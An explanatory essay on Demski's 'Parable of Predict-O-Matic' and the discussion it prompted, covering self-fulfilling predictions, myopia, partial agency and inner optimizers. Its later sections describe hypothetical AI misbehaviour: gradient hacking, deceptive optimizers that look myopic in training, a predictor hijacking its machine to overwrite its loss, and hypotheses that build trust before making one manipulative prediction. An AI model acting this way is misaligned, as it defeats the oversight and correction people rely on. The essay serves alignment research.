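# The Parable of Predict-O-Matic and how a pure predictor can come to steer events

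## The story and the question it asks

"The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is a short story about an artificial intelligence whose only job is to make accurate predictions. Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), posted it on the forum LessWrong on 15 October 2019. Its characters argue about how such a machine will behave once many people rely on it. Training rewards it only for accuracy, and nobody has given it a view about how the world should go. But because people act on its predictions, some of them will help make themselves true. If training rewards every prediction that comes true, it may also reward those that came true only because the machine made them, and the machine may end up steering events.

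Demski came to the story from a more abstract question. In *Partial Agency* (2019), an essay from a few weeks earlier, he asked why learning systems so often optimize through some of the ways they can affect the world and ignore others. For example, a weather forecaster who makes a mistake revises the forecast rather than trying to change the weather. Demski wanted to know why training would make a machine behave the same way, and whether that behavior would last.

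### Predictions that change their outcomes

Alignment researchers call a machine of this kind an oracle AI. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines it as an AI that makes predictions about the world but does not autonomously pursue goals. A founder who asks a program how likely her company is to succeed, and gets back only a number, is using an oracle. The idea is old, but people are still working on it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that is meant not to favor any of the outcomes its answers could bring about, and they argue that it would be safer than an AI that acts.

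A performative prediction is one that can change the outcome it is about. Many forecasts have no such effect. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, points out that icebergs do not respond to a captain's warning, whereas a recognized oracle with influence over a market has to account for how people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use traffic forecasts as an everyday example. When a service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up, which makes the forecast wrong. Other forecasts make themselves come true. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions a more serious case, predictions of mortality, which affect how people use healthcare and so affect mortality.

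The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast necessarily makes itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied with a mathematical argument that a public prediction of this sort can be right, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell. Let p be the published prediction, a number between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows once people have read it. The prediction is correct if R(p) = p, and a p with this property is called a fixed point. The graph of R runs across a square from the left edge to the right. If it has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where R(p) = p. So at least one correct public prediction exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the prediction.

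The argument leaves room for more than one accurate answer. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) returns to the founder, whose investors will also read the oracle's answer about her company. If the answer is 0.1, investors stay away and the chance of success really is 0.1. If it is 0.9, the company attracts money and effort, and the chance really is 0.9. In Heitzig's example, 0.8 is also accurate, though only precariously. The three answers lead to very different outcomes for the company.

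A fixed point is a self-fulfilling prophecy when it comes true because someone announced it and another prediction could have led to a different outcome. Simon's paper on election polls contains a clear case, which Nuño Sempere quotes in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*. Simon found that a pollster can always publish at least one figure that the vote will confirm and that leaves the winner unchanged. There may also be figures that would elect a candidate who would have lost without a published poll, and because the vote would still match the figure, checking the pollster's record would reveal no error.

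*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes an experiment in which a predictor's accuracy rose although the predictor did not improve. Participants could take one box, which held either nothing or three dollars, or take both that box and a second, which always held one dollar. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the uncertain box held money only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. In fact, no AI was making predictions. For five rounds, the prediction was always "one box" for one group and always "both" for the other. Across the 201 participants, the accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behaviour. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. That is a little generous, since the rise came from the group facing "both",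 whose members found the uncertain box empty every time and so had an ordinary reason to start taking the extra dollar. Still, anyone who saw only the accuracy figures would have concluded that the AI was getting better.

The source of the training data determines whether such effects can reduce a machine's error during training. In offline training, the data are already fixed, so a model that learns from last year's traffic records cannot alter last year's traffic. In online training, which Demski had in mind, the outcomes arrive after the system has released its predictions. For example, a traffic service might issue a forecast every morning and adjust its model every evening using that day's traffic, which its readers affected by responding to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a predictor can then achieve a low error either by fitting conditions as they stand, which they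 call learning, or by pushing conditions towards a state that is easier to predict, which they call steering. The design of Bengio and colleagues is offline for this reason, so the outcomes of deployed answers never feed back into training.

Understanding the story's ending requires the idea of an inner optimizer, a part of a trained system that pursues an aim of its own, which may differ from the aim that training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word mesa-optimization for the case in which a learned model is itself an optimizer. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that left descendants, but the animals that resulted seek food and avoid pain. According to Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020), an inner optimizer has to do well by the official measure during training,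 or training would remove it, but it could behave arbitrarily badly in new circumstances.

### What the characters argue

Two days after posting the story, Demski went back over the characters' arguments and discussed how far they hold up.

An intern opens the debate by saying that a question may have several fixed points, or predictions that would come true if announced, so Predict-O-Matic will have to choose among them. Researchers working on real designs have since raised the same concern. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), even a purely predictive AI might in effect get to choose freely which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. Heitzig considers this freedom more troubling than the influence itself, because people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answers. If 0.9 and 0.1 would both be self-fulfilling answers to "how likely is my company to succeed?",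 the question gives no reason to prefer either. Whatever rule breaks the tie will affect what happens, and a capable system could learn to exploit that rule.

A mathematician in the story doubts that the machine chooses anything. The learning algorithm only adjusts the machine's outputs to be more like past observations. It never compares possible futures to pick one. It may settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it may equally cycle between predictions or keep changing without ever settling. The traffic service shows how cycling could happen. It forecasts a clear road, drivers crowd in, and the next update makes it forecast a jam. Drivers then stay away, and the following update restores the forecast of a clear road. Demski himself compares this to fashion. Common knowledge of a trend can lock it in, as with neckties in business, while other trends stop working once everybody follows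 them.

The mathematician also contrasts Predict-O-Matic with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings it more reward, and Demski thinks there is something important in this contrast. During training, a predictor is given the answer it should have produced and is updated towards producing it. A reinforcement learner receives only a score, which it can raise in any way that works.

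On the narrower dispute about choosing, Demski's comments imply that the intern is right about machines that search for consistent answers, while the mathematician is closer to the truth about most machines that people train. Logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, models fixed points explicitly, and its designer can have it select the best one by some criterion. This requires an exhaustive search that takes a great deal of computation. More ordinary algorithms typically don't guarantee a fixed point. Demski added in a later exchange that a learner may still drift into self-fulfilling answers without searching for them.

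The economist first proposes decision markets as a model. In these, traders bet on what would follow from each of several options, and whoever runs the market acts on the prices, so the bets help to decide what happens. Later the economist settles on prediction markets, where traders bet on what will happen and profit by improving on the current price. This is closer to the mathematician's picture, because the market pays for better information and is not set up to make decisions. One weakness is that a trader who can influence events may profit by causing a surprise. Demski later called this part of the story rather loose, because the economist leaves most of the earlier points unanswered and proposes a new model.

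The engineer makes the strangest arguments. The first is that Predict-O-Matic doesn't represent its answer separately from what it expects to observe. Asking it how likely an event is, given that it predicts the event, is therefore the same as asking how likely the event is given that it happens, and that probability is one. The second is that the machine might maximize prediction error, through some principle of duality by which minimizing in one direction means maximizing in another. Demski described this as a conjecture that occurred to him while writing. He thinks of the engineer as trying to win over the boss with wild but impressive-sounding claims.

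None of them foresees the ending, in which the narrator addresses something inside the network. Sempere quotes the line "You are a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically." The cluster produces useful information, so the learning algorithm keeps it. It can then give up a little accuracy for other purposes, because its contribution outweighs the loss. The cluster is an inner optimizer, and Demski says he was hinting in particular at gradient hacking, in which part of a network shapes its own outputs so that training leaves it in place.

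### Four dangers

Sempere sorted the story's problems into four categories and looked for real-life examples of each. The categories are useful because the dangers depend on different assumptions, which the characters tend not to separate.

A prediction can fulfill itself simply because people act on it, even if no part of the machine that made it has a goal. The story's example is the stock market: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise."

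The push towards a legible, predictable world comes from selecting for low error among self-fulfilling answers. Some of these answers describe regular events and others describe messy ones, and the selection favours the regular ones. The story borrows an image from Orwell, "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome", to show that regular outcomes are not necessarily good.

Sempere calls the third danger markets for entropy. It creates the opposite incentive, since someone who can bet on an unlikely event and then cause it has a reason to make the world less predictable. The story's example is "You could flood the streets with jelly beans." Sempere notes that rules against insider trading exist partly to stop executives from betting against their own company and then ruining it.

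The last of the four assumptions, unwanted agency, appears in the story's ending as the strategic cluster. It is the most demanding because it requires training to produce an inner optimizer.

The real cases Sempere collected support some of these better than others. The evidence is strongest for markets for entropy. In 2017 Delphi Analytica published an apparently fake poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead in a Michigan Senate race. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on the sitting senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. The suspected motives were mischief first and profit second. The evidence for self-fulfilling prophecies is weaker. Sempere thinks it plausible that confident forecasts of a Clinton victory lowered turnout in 2016 and contributed to her defeat. He also cites a 2014 projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases that helped set off the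 response that prevented them. If these forecasts had the effects he suggests, both helped make themselves false. They show that published predictions can influence events, but not that a predictor gains by it.

Sempere's main example of the push towards predictability is permanent surnames, which governments introduced for their own purposes because they made populations easier to tax and conscript. He asked readers for more cases. He lists no examples of unwanted agency. In most of his examples, people use predictions to steer events, so they provide little evidence about whether a machine would start steering events unprompted.

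### What the story was for

Demski wrote that his main concern was to understand what is going on in a system like Predict-O-Matic, rather than to build safe oracles. A machine that reliably ignores its influence on the future would be good for some purposes, and one that reliably takes it into account would be good for others. Readers have mostly taken the parable as a warning about oracles, a reading the dialogue invites because the characters keep arguing over whether things will turn out well or terribly. When another writer asked for scenarios in which Predict-O-Matic "goes wrong", Demski asked what should count as going wrong. He distinguished a tendency towards self-fulfilling prophecies from making them strategically to reduce error, and both from manipulating the world towards some further end.

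He also doesn't endorse any character's view of what will happen. Fiction let him have characters explain their positions confidently, without the caveats an essay would have needed. He meant the ending partly as a sign that everyone had got it wrong because the subject is very complicated.

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimization, objected that the characters all discuss asymptotic performance, meaning what the machine would do after unlimited training, and ignore inductive bias, meaning the kinds of solution that training tends to find first. Many different networks can fit the same data about equally well, and an inner optimizer might emerge simply because it is among the easier ones to find, whether or not unlimited training would favour it. Demski accepted the objection and said the ending had been a bit of a nod to this point, but he added that inductive bias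 is a complicated notion for any system that does not strictly follow the rules of Bayesian probability.

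## Myopia, partial agency and inner optimizers

Demski did not think that rewarding accuracy is enough to produce a manipulator. *Partial Agency* argues that ordinary training tends to work against manipulation, even where manipulation would lower a system's total error. Partial agency is his term for using only some of the available channels of influence, whereas a full agent would use all of them. For example, a forecaster revises a belief about the weather but doesn't try to change the weather. People do the reverse with desires, changing the world rather than what they want. An AI that could disable its off switch but doesn't is also a partial agent.

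Demski had long assumed that any capable system would tend towards full agency, and that attempts to engineer something less would fail. But partial agency is common in nature, and for beliefs it is exactly what people want. He began to suspect that learning produces it by default.

### Why manipulation may not pay its way

His main example involves two questions. Suppose a network's answer to the first can affect the right answer to the second. If it answers the first as well as it can, its loss (the measure of its error) might be 0.3 on the first question and 0.7 on the second. If it gives a less accurate first answer that makes the second question much easier, the losses might be 0.4 and 0.1. This reduces the total loss from 1.0 to 0.5.

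Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each internal parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss on the current example. Let m be a parameter between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the network shades its first answer. The first loss is then 0.3 + 0.1m, so the update after the first question lowers m. The second loss is 0.7 − 0.6m, but the update after the second question doesn't raise m, because it takes that question and its right answer as given. It strengthens whatever parts of the network produced the easy answer, and m played no part in producing it. Over many such pairs of questions, m drifts to zero, even though m = 1 would halve the total error.

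The later reward could still reach the connections that shade the first answer if those same connections also happened to exploit the easy second question. Demski considers this possible but fragile, because other parts of the network could give the easy answer just as well without having taken the earlier loss. He compares these parts to parasites on the manipulative strategy. They share the reward, so the manipulating part may not gain enough to make up for its loss, and the parts that answer the first question properly keep growing stronger.

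We can express the same point with a loss l(w, w*), where both arguments are the network's weights. The first argument represents their legitimate effect on the loss, through the quality of each prediction on its own question. The second represents their effect through the influence of one answer on later questions. A full optimizer would follow the sum of the two derivatives, ∂l/∂w + ∂l/∂w*. Ordinary training follows only ∂l/∂w and treats w* as a constant. Machine learning engineers call this a stop-gradient when they do it deliberately, and Demski claims that supervised learning (training on examples with right answers attached) behaves as if it contained one.

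Game theory has a similar structure. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others do, or a* = argmax f(a, a*), where the second a* reflects that the others know the player's strategy and have adapted to it. The player maximizes over only the first argument, which can leave the player worse off. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver known for going straight will win more often, but the equilibrium calculation leaves out the value of that reputation.

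Reinforcement learning differs because it explicitly tracks how actions affect later rewards. Given the same two questions, a reinforcement learner could attribute the low loss on the second to the shaded first answer, and m would rise. Demski describes this as the learner's ability to coordinate with itself across time. But reinforcement learners usually discount distant rewards, which makes them somewhat short-sighted too.

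Rohin Shah suggested in a comment that the explanation was often simpler. Learning algorithms typically treat each example as an independent draw, so they cannot represent the influence of one example on the next. Demski at first agreed, then decided that independence was irrelevant, because the argument also works for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that does not assume independence and weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and predictive record. A manipulating hypothesis with most of the weight might make the world easier to predict, but a parasitic hypothesis would get the same easy questions without the extra loss needed to make them easy. With the losses above, measured in natural logarithms, the parasite loses 0.4 on each pair of questions and the manipulator 0.5. After fifty pairs, the odds have shifted toward the parasite by a factor of about 148. Eventually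 the manipulator has too little weight to influence anything.

Another reader proposed evolutionary algorithms as a counterexample. These keep a population of networks and copy the ones that score best, so the reader argued that a network whose answers make the next round easier should spread. Demski replied that every network faces the same easier round, so the one that caused it gains no advantage over the others. The reader withdrew the argument. Demski's reply depends on all the networks sharing one world. He granted that full agency becomes possible if designers can simulate the whole environment and rerun it, because they can then optimize from outside it.

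Shah had a more basic concern, that a model able to reason could work all this out for itself. If it was really trying to maximize something about the history of the world, it should then move towards full agency whatever its training had encouraged. In reply, Demski claimed only that training can reward partial agency "if the rules of the game remain intact", and he accepted that a very intelligent system might change the rules.

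### A definition of myopia

Four days after publishing the story, Demski tried to define short-sightedness in a system more exactly. He imagined a system that makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards. A generalized objective assigns a weight f_n(i) to reward i when the system makes decision n. Under absolute myopia, f_n(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise, so each decision counts only its own reward. Under episodic myopia, the weight is 1 for every reward in the same episode and 0 outside it. Exponential discounting sets the weight to c^(i−n), with c usually below 1, so later rewards count less.

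Suppose a system has three questions to answer. If it answers each as well as it can, it earns rewards of 5, 5 and 5. If it slightly distorts the first answer, it earns 4, 9 and 5. Its choice depends on how it weights the three rewards when it gives the first answer.

| Objective | Weights at the first decision | Value of 5, 5, 5 | Value of 4, 9, 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 4 | Straight answer |
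| Discounting, c = 0.2 | 1, 0.2, 0.04 | 6.2 | 6.0 | Straight answer |
| Discounting, c = 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 8.75 | 9.75 | Shaded answer |
| One episode of three questions | 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 18 | Shaded answer |

Shading loses 1 now and gains 4 one step later, so a discounting system does it whenever its discount factor c is above one quarter. A moderately short-sighted system will therefore still shade if the later gain is large enough. Only absolute myopia rules out shading however large the later gain is.

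Under Demski's broader definition, an objective is myopic if no single list of weights on the rewards fits all its decisions. Absolute myopia qualifies because only the second reward counts at the second decision, and shading the first answer would have raised that reward from 5 to 9. An absolutely myopic system never acts on this preference, because it has already given the first answer by then. The definition also assumes that decisions aren't coordinated for mutual benefit, since such coordination would move the system back towards full agency.

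Demski concedes that absolute myopia, though it rules out lying today to make tomorrow's questions easier, still lets a system choose whichever self-fulfilling prophecy scores best. Suppose the third question has two answers that would each come true if announced. One leads to an orderly outcome that is easy to predict in detail and earns 9, while the other leads to a messier outcome and earns 5. An absolutely myopic system picks the first. This choice fits the definition because the system maximizes the reward for its present answer and gives up nothing on any other question.

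He also tried a wider definition, in which a system is myopic if it passes up some changes that would leave every reward at least as high and some higher. This does cover a predictor that declines to pick the convenient prophecy. He found it unsatisfying because it describes only what the system fails to do and gives a designer no positive target for training.

### An objective over the answer alone

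Hubinger thought the problem depended on whether a system's objective is over states of the world, its own experience, or its output. An objective over the world too easily leads to full agency. An objective over experience could lead the system to gather resources for running simulations of itself, in order to control what it experiences. He wanted a system that tries to produce the best prediction, with an objective over its output that completely disregards the output's consequences. It might still make a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he was not very concerned about that as long as nothing inside the system was choosing among such prophecies for reasons of its own.

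Demski worried that the distinction might be empty. Any goal U over states of the world can be converted into a goal V over outputs, where V(a) is the expected value of U if the system produces output a. V depends only on the output, yet a system that maximizes V behaves exactly like one that maximizes U. Demski supposed that Hubinger must have meant a sufficiently simple goal over outputs. Hubinger agreed with the worry and said he had almost written "simple", but he didn't think simplicity was the right measure. He wanted a function of the output "that doesn't go through the consequences of said output".

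This answers the objection, since computing V requires forecasting consequences. It also makes the requirement harder to verify, because the requirement now concerns how a system arrives at its valuation, and we can learn little about that from a record of good answers. Another commenter added that "output" has to mean the answer as the program's code formally defines it. If it meant the physical contents of some memory cells, the objective would be about the world again.

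### Inner optimizers

So far the case against manipulation has relied on competition inside the network, where the part that manipulates is penalized and parasites take the benefit. An inner optimizer could avoid this competition. Demski notes in *Partial Agency* that when an inner optimizer emerges, all the updates end up feeding through one coherent structure. The same part then skews the first answer and benefits on the second. Rivals would struggle to share the benefit because they lack enough information about the plan to exploit it.

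An inner optimizer can be a problem even if it doesn't manipulate its training data. It could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term goals, or it could be truly short-sighted but have a goal quite different from accuracy. Hubinger made a similar point in reply to the essay, arguing that a full agent can behave myopically during training, either because it discounts the future or because it is deceptive, and that training would then keep it. As he had with the story, he also pointed to inductive bias, since full agency might often be the simpler algorithm. Demski replied that a theory could still treat what training favours in the limit as a separate question.

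Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, objected that even a system that doesn't optimize for future questions might manipulate the present one. Training could produce an inner optimizer that aims to minimize the loss, meaning the number stored at a particular location in the computer's memory. For a long time it would do this best by giving good answers, and it would do well on very diverse questions. Once it understood its situation well enough, it might output a string that exploits a flaw in the software handling its answers, take over the machine and overwrite the number. Demski accepted this. He had treated myopia as the same thing as changing beliefs to fit the world, but now said that myopia was probably the weaker condition.

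Another commenter thought a system could come to care about a memory location, but that this was very unlikely because training should favour aims that are simple and easy to specify in terms of the system's inputs. The commenter compared it to an animal wanting to spread its DNA. An animal can feel pain directly, but it would need an elaborate model of the world to represent that desire. The counterargument in the thread was that simpler aims would score slightly worse on diverse data, so enough further training might replace them. A deceptive optimizer might also appear first.

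Another comment described how a system's goal could change without any new reward. Suppose a system at first aims for accurate answers, then learns that a certain memory location stores the supposedly correct ones. Because the two always match, the system associates them, and its goal may gradually shift from the answers to the memory location. This could happen even after training has ended. If training continued, labelling errors would reinforce the shift, because a system that aimed to match the stored labels would do so better than one that aimed for the truth.

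Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, written with more recent models in mind, argues that seeking reward is one of a family of simple motives that fit training as well as possible. A system with an unrelated long-term aim needs extra reasoning to conclude that it should do well in training for now, and training may remove that reasoning. This makes an aim close to the score more plausible than the pain analogy suggests, though it gives no particular reason to expect that aim to be a memory location. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that such motives will arise.

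According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, these systems might care only about reward or success in the current episode or task, which would make them less likely to collude across actions. There are already some signs of this type of misbehaviour. But caring only about the current episode is what Demski calls episodic myopia, which is weaker than absolute myopia. If all three questions in the table belonged to one task, such a system would still skew its first answer.

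Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, described another way the competition argument could fail in a comment on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a reply to the story. A predictor that weighs many hypotheses by their past accuracy may include some that are intelligent agents with goals of their own. Such a hypothesis can predict correctly in order to gain weight. For example, if it starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against a rival, and regularly gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 where the rival gives 0.8, the two have equal weight after about 59 predictions. It then makes one prediction designed to have irreversible effects. If that prediction turns out false, the hypothesis loses weight, but perhaps too late to matter. If the prediction is self-fulfilling, the hypothesis gains even more weight.

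This differs from the two-question case in its timing. There the manipulator gave up a little accuracy on every pair of questions and slowly lost ground to parasites. Kosoy's agent gives up no accuracy until the end, and then does so once, when it may no longer need the predictor to rely on it. Kosoy also offers a more speculative reason to expect such hypotheses, drawing on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A powerful enough predictor may consider that its universe might be a simulation run by some other agent, and may then make the predictions that agent would want.

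### Paying for surprises

In the story, the economist's prediction market suggests that rewards for accuracy might even encourage unpredictability. A share in such a market typically pays one dollar if an event happens. If the event looks unlikely and a share costs 5 cents, someone who buys one and then causes the event makes 95 cents, while someone who correctly bets on the expected outcome at 95 cents makes 5 cents. Traders make money by correcting the market's price, and people who can make that price wrong can make the largest corrections.

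The fake Delphi Analytica poll, which put Kid Rock ahead 30% to 26%, shows part of this mechanism. Anyone who expected the poll to collapse could have bought shares in the sitting senator's re-election at the lowered price and waited. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes FiveThirtyEight, which attributed the suspicion that the motive was mischief and profit to the political scientist Michael McDonald. A statement on behalf of Delphi Analytica denied that its purpose was to move markets. Still, that market had by far its busiest day of the year the day after the poll came out.

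The poll changed the forecast rather than the election, so it is weaker evidence than the economist's argument needs. It may also have affected events, since Kid Rock shared the results and soon afterwards promised to take a "hard look" at running. Sempere's other case has the same limitation. ReplicationMarkets, a project that forecast whether scientific findings would hold up, paid participants partly by comparing their survey answers with one another's. Its organizers found that about a third of the surveys in one round came from a coordinated attack. The attackers exploited the payment rule but had no influence over whether the findings were true.

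The engineer's claim about duality was based on Demski's idea that the economist's argument might follow from a general principle. Let f(x, y) be the accuracy of a system, where x is its predictions and y is the part of the world it can influence. Suppose training rewards any improvement in f that comes through x and ignores changes that come through y. A part of the system that can alter y then has an incentive to make the current predictions less accurate by changing y, because it will be rewarded when x is corrected.

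A reader illustrated this with the function f(x, y) = 1 − 2^(−xy). At x = 10 and y = 1, f is just under 1, so there is almost nothing left to gain. If the system switches y to −1, f falls to −1,023, but the system isn't penalized for the drop. Moving x to −10 then restores f to just under 1 and earns credit for an improvement of about 1,024. By switching y back and repeating the process, the system can collect unlimited credit without ending up more accurate than when it started.

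Demski thought that with the usual logarithmic measure of loss, this incentive would favour events that are surprising given current expectations and, if repeated, would push the world towards maximum randomness. He compared the result to a system learning to fight with itself, because no single objective describes what it does. Evolution is similar in that selection depends on relative success, so a gene that lowers its rivals' reproduction can spread just as well as one that raises its own carriers' reproduction. However, genes can rarely affect their rivals in this way.

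He said he had little trust in this reasoning. He mainly doubted the separation of x from y. If a predictor can affect the world only through its predictions, both channels run through the same output. Training will therefore also score any answer the predictor uses to upset the world.

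## How a predictor can reach self-fulfilling answers without seeking them

Two days after Demski posted the story, John_Maxwell argued that a machine like Predict-O-Matic would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He had in mind a predictor with no special awareness of itself, which would search any records of its own past behaviour for patterns as it would any other data. Its model of the world may come to contain a machine called Predict-O-Matic that is usually right, but nothing in the model identifies that machine as the predictor itself. Maxwell called this dualism. He offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply how such a predictor might still go wrong.

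Maxwell replied that the machine can't take its own answer as given, though the engineer in the story reasons as if it could. He said this would require time travel, because the machine has no answer until it has finished predicting. As long as its input data stay the same while it works, its output is never among its inputs.

He contrasted this with a prominent stock analyst who believes a company's shares are overvalued and will still be in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that readers will sell the shares, which will then no longer be overvalued. So the analyst drops the column and looks for one that would still be true after people had read it. This search for a fixed point is an extra step beyond the original forecast. Maxwell thought a program that simply turns data into forecasts would not take this step unless someone had built it in.

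A predictor might still need to forecast its own next answer if that answer mattered to the question. Simulating itself would mean simulating a machine that was also simulating itself, and so on without end. Maxwell thought the machine would either get stuck, which is useless but not necessarily dangerous, or fall back on a rough description of itself based on its track record. Demski agreed with much of this, but he thought a predictor could learn a good deal about its next answer from its earlier ones, provided they weren't changing too fast.

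Hubinger disagreed with the starting assumption. He argued that training favours simple models, and that a predictor with a separate model of itself would store the same information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its picture of the world. A simpler network would use one mechanism for both, and would in effect identify with its model of itself. Maxwell answered that the training data usually contain nothing about the model, so it has to learn about itself by observation, as neuroscientists learn about brains. Similarly, a file-compression program is not especially good at compressing its own source code.

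Hubinger replied that the relevant simplicity is the trained network's, and the network does contain the prediction machinery. Maxwell then granted that a network might be able to model itself unusually easily, but he still saw no reason for it to recognize itself. Someone can assume that two staplers work the same way without thinking they are the same stapler. They left the matter there. Maxwell's distinction is sound, but it is reassuring only if a predictor has to recognize itself before it can give self-fulfilling answers.

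### Learning from outcomes that predictions have changed

Different assumptions about training were a second source of disagreement. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Maxwell's post, had argued that training would weed out a predictor that ignored its own influence, because its forecasts would fail, and would favour one that found fixed points. Maxwell couldn't see how, because he was imagining offline training, where the data are already fixed, while Finnveden was imagining online training.

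Finnveden described a learner that changes at random after each prediction, by an amount proportional to its error, so it stops changing only when its predictions come true. It doesn't need to model the effects of its predictions for this to happen.

Maxwell said this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design he had meant. Finnveden partly agreed, but pointed out that the people training the machine might not notice the difference. They would still be showing it what happened and correcting its errors, so they could think they were doing ordinary supervised learning even after its predictions had begun to shape events. I think this is the more worrying part of his argument, because a developer could switch from one kind of training to the other just by retraining a popular product on recent data.

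Finnveden's random learner is a special case, however. As *Partial Agency* argues, gradient descent doesn't directly reward a prediction for changing the outcome. In a comment on the same post, Vanessa Kosoy gives a model in which a learner reaches a self-fulfilling answer even without that direct reward.

Kosoy first considered how a predictor would answer a question with a very long answer, such as the text of a future president's inauguration speech. It couldn't list a probability for every possible speech, and the most probable speech might be quite unlike a typical one. She concluded that it would be sensible for the predictor to draw one speech at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. If a prediction is self-fulfilling, drawing it produces evidence for it, which makes the predictor more likely to draw it again.

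Her model has only two outcomes, A and B. When the machine predicts A, A follows 99% of the time and B 1%. When it predicts B, B always follows. The machine doesn't model the effect of its predictions on the outcome. It treats the probability of A as fixed across rounds, estimates it from past outcomes, and draws its predictions from that estimate.

Suppose the machine predicts B with frequency f. B then occurs every time the machine predicts it, and also in 1% of the remaining rounds, so its total frequency is f + 0.01(1 − f). This is higher than f whenever f is below 1, so B occurs slightly more often than the machine estimated, and the machine raises its estimate. The estimate can settle only at f = 1, where the machine always predicts B and is always right.

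By our own calculation, a machine that starts at f = 0.5 will get outcome B with frequency 0.505. If its developers retrain it from scratch on each new batch of outcomes, f passes 0.75 after 69 rounds and 0.99 after 390. But Kosoy's learner gives all its past experience equal weight, so each new outcome moves it less than the one before. On average, its remaining distance from f = 1 halves only when the number of predictions grows by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Her result is correct in the limit, but with such a slight imbalance it would never matter in practice for a learner of this kind. If predicting A produced A only half the time, a fourfold increase in the number of predictions would halve the distance.

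For the machine to end up always predicting B, B must also come true every time it is predicted. If it did so only 99.5% of the time, the machine would settle at predicting B in two thirds of rounds. So how far and how fast a learner drifts toward self-fulfilling answers depends on how strongly people respond to its predictions and how heavily it weighs recent data.

### Where the starting point decides

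Kosoy's model has a single resting place. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* contains an example with several. In it, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives the resulting probability of a run as

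f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the three fixed points. Suppose the newspaper publishes a figure, observes how often runs follow, and publishes that frequency as its next figure. The table shows our own calculation of how the figure changes from two starting points.

| Updates so far | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
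| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |

The first sequence heads for 0.1 and the second for 0.9. The fixed point at 0.6 divides them, because a figure that starts slightly above or below it moves further away. The newspaper corrects its figure honestly at every step and never compares a world where the bank is probably safe with one where it probably fails. The sequences diverge only because their first figures differ, which might only reflect whether the AI learned from calm years or from a crisis.

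The paper treats this as a possible advantage, because a system trained this way ends up making accurate predictions without selecting among fixed points to serve any goal. That removes one danger, but an arbitrary starting point may still ruin the bank's customers.

Demski described a similar process with one person in place of a crowd. Someone often asks Predict-O-Matic what they are going to do, and tends to do whatever it predicts if they can see how to. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its next predictions work even better as suggestions. In an exchange with Maxwell, Demski said that the machine and the person together carry out an optimization that neither is attempting alone. He added that a predictor able to foresee this process might skip ahead to where it leads, so some of the convergence would happen inside the machine.

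### Predictors that don't recognize themselves

Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, whose example shows how a predictor can give a self-fulfilling answer while modeling itself as just another object.

Suppose the predictor has somehow formed a simple theory about the metal box on its user's desk, which is in fact the predictor itself. The theory is that the box always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. Now the user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The answer depends on how much effort the user puts into protecting them, which depends on what the box tells the user.

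So the predictor works out what the box will answer. It finds the probabilities that would come true if announced, then identifies the one that would lead to the most paperclips. If the records are insecure, the user will keep more on paper and need more clips, so the box should give the lowest of these probabilities. The user will respond to that figure by making it true, so it is the correct forecast. By giving it, the predictor confirms its theory of the box.

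The timing argument does not rule out the example in Bunthut's comment, because the predictor never simulates itself in detail. It needs only a crude theory, which becomes accurate because the predictor acts as the theory describes. The example's weakness is that it does not explain why a predictor would first suspect the box of favouring paperclips, when a more natural theory would be that the box is usually right. But once a predictor has adopted such a theory, the predictor's own record will not refute it.

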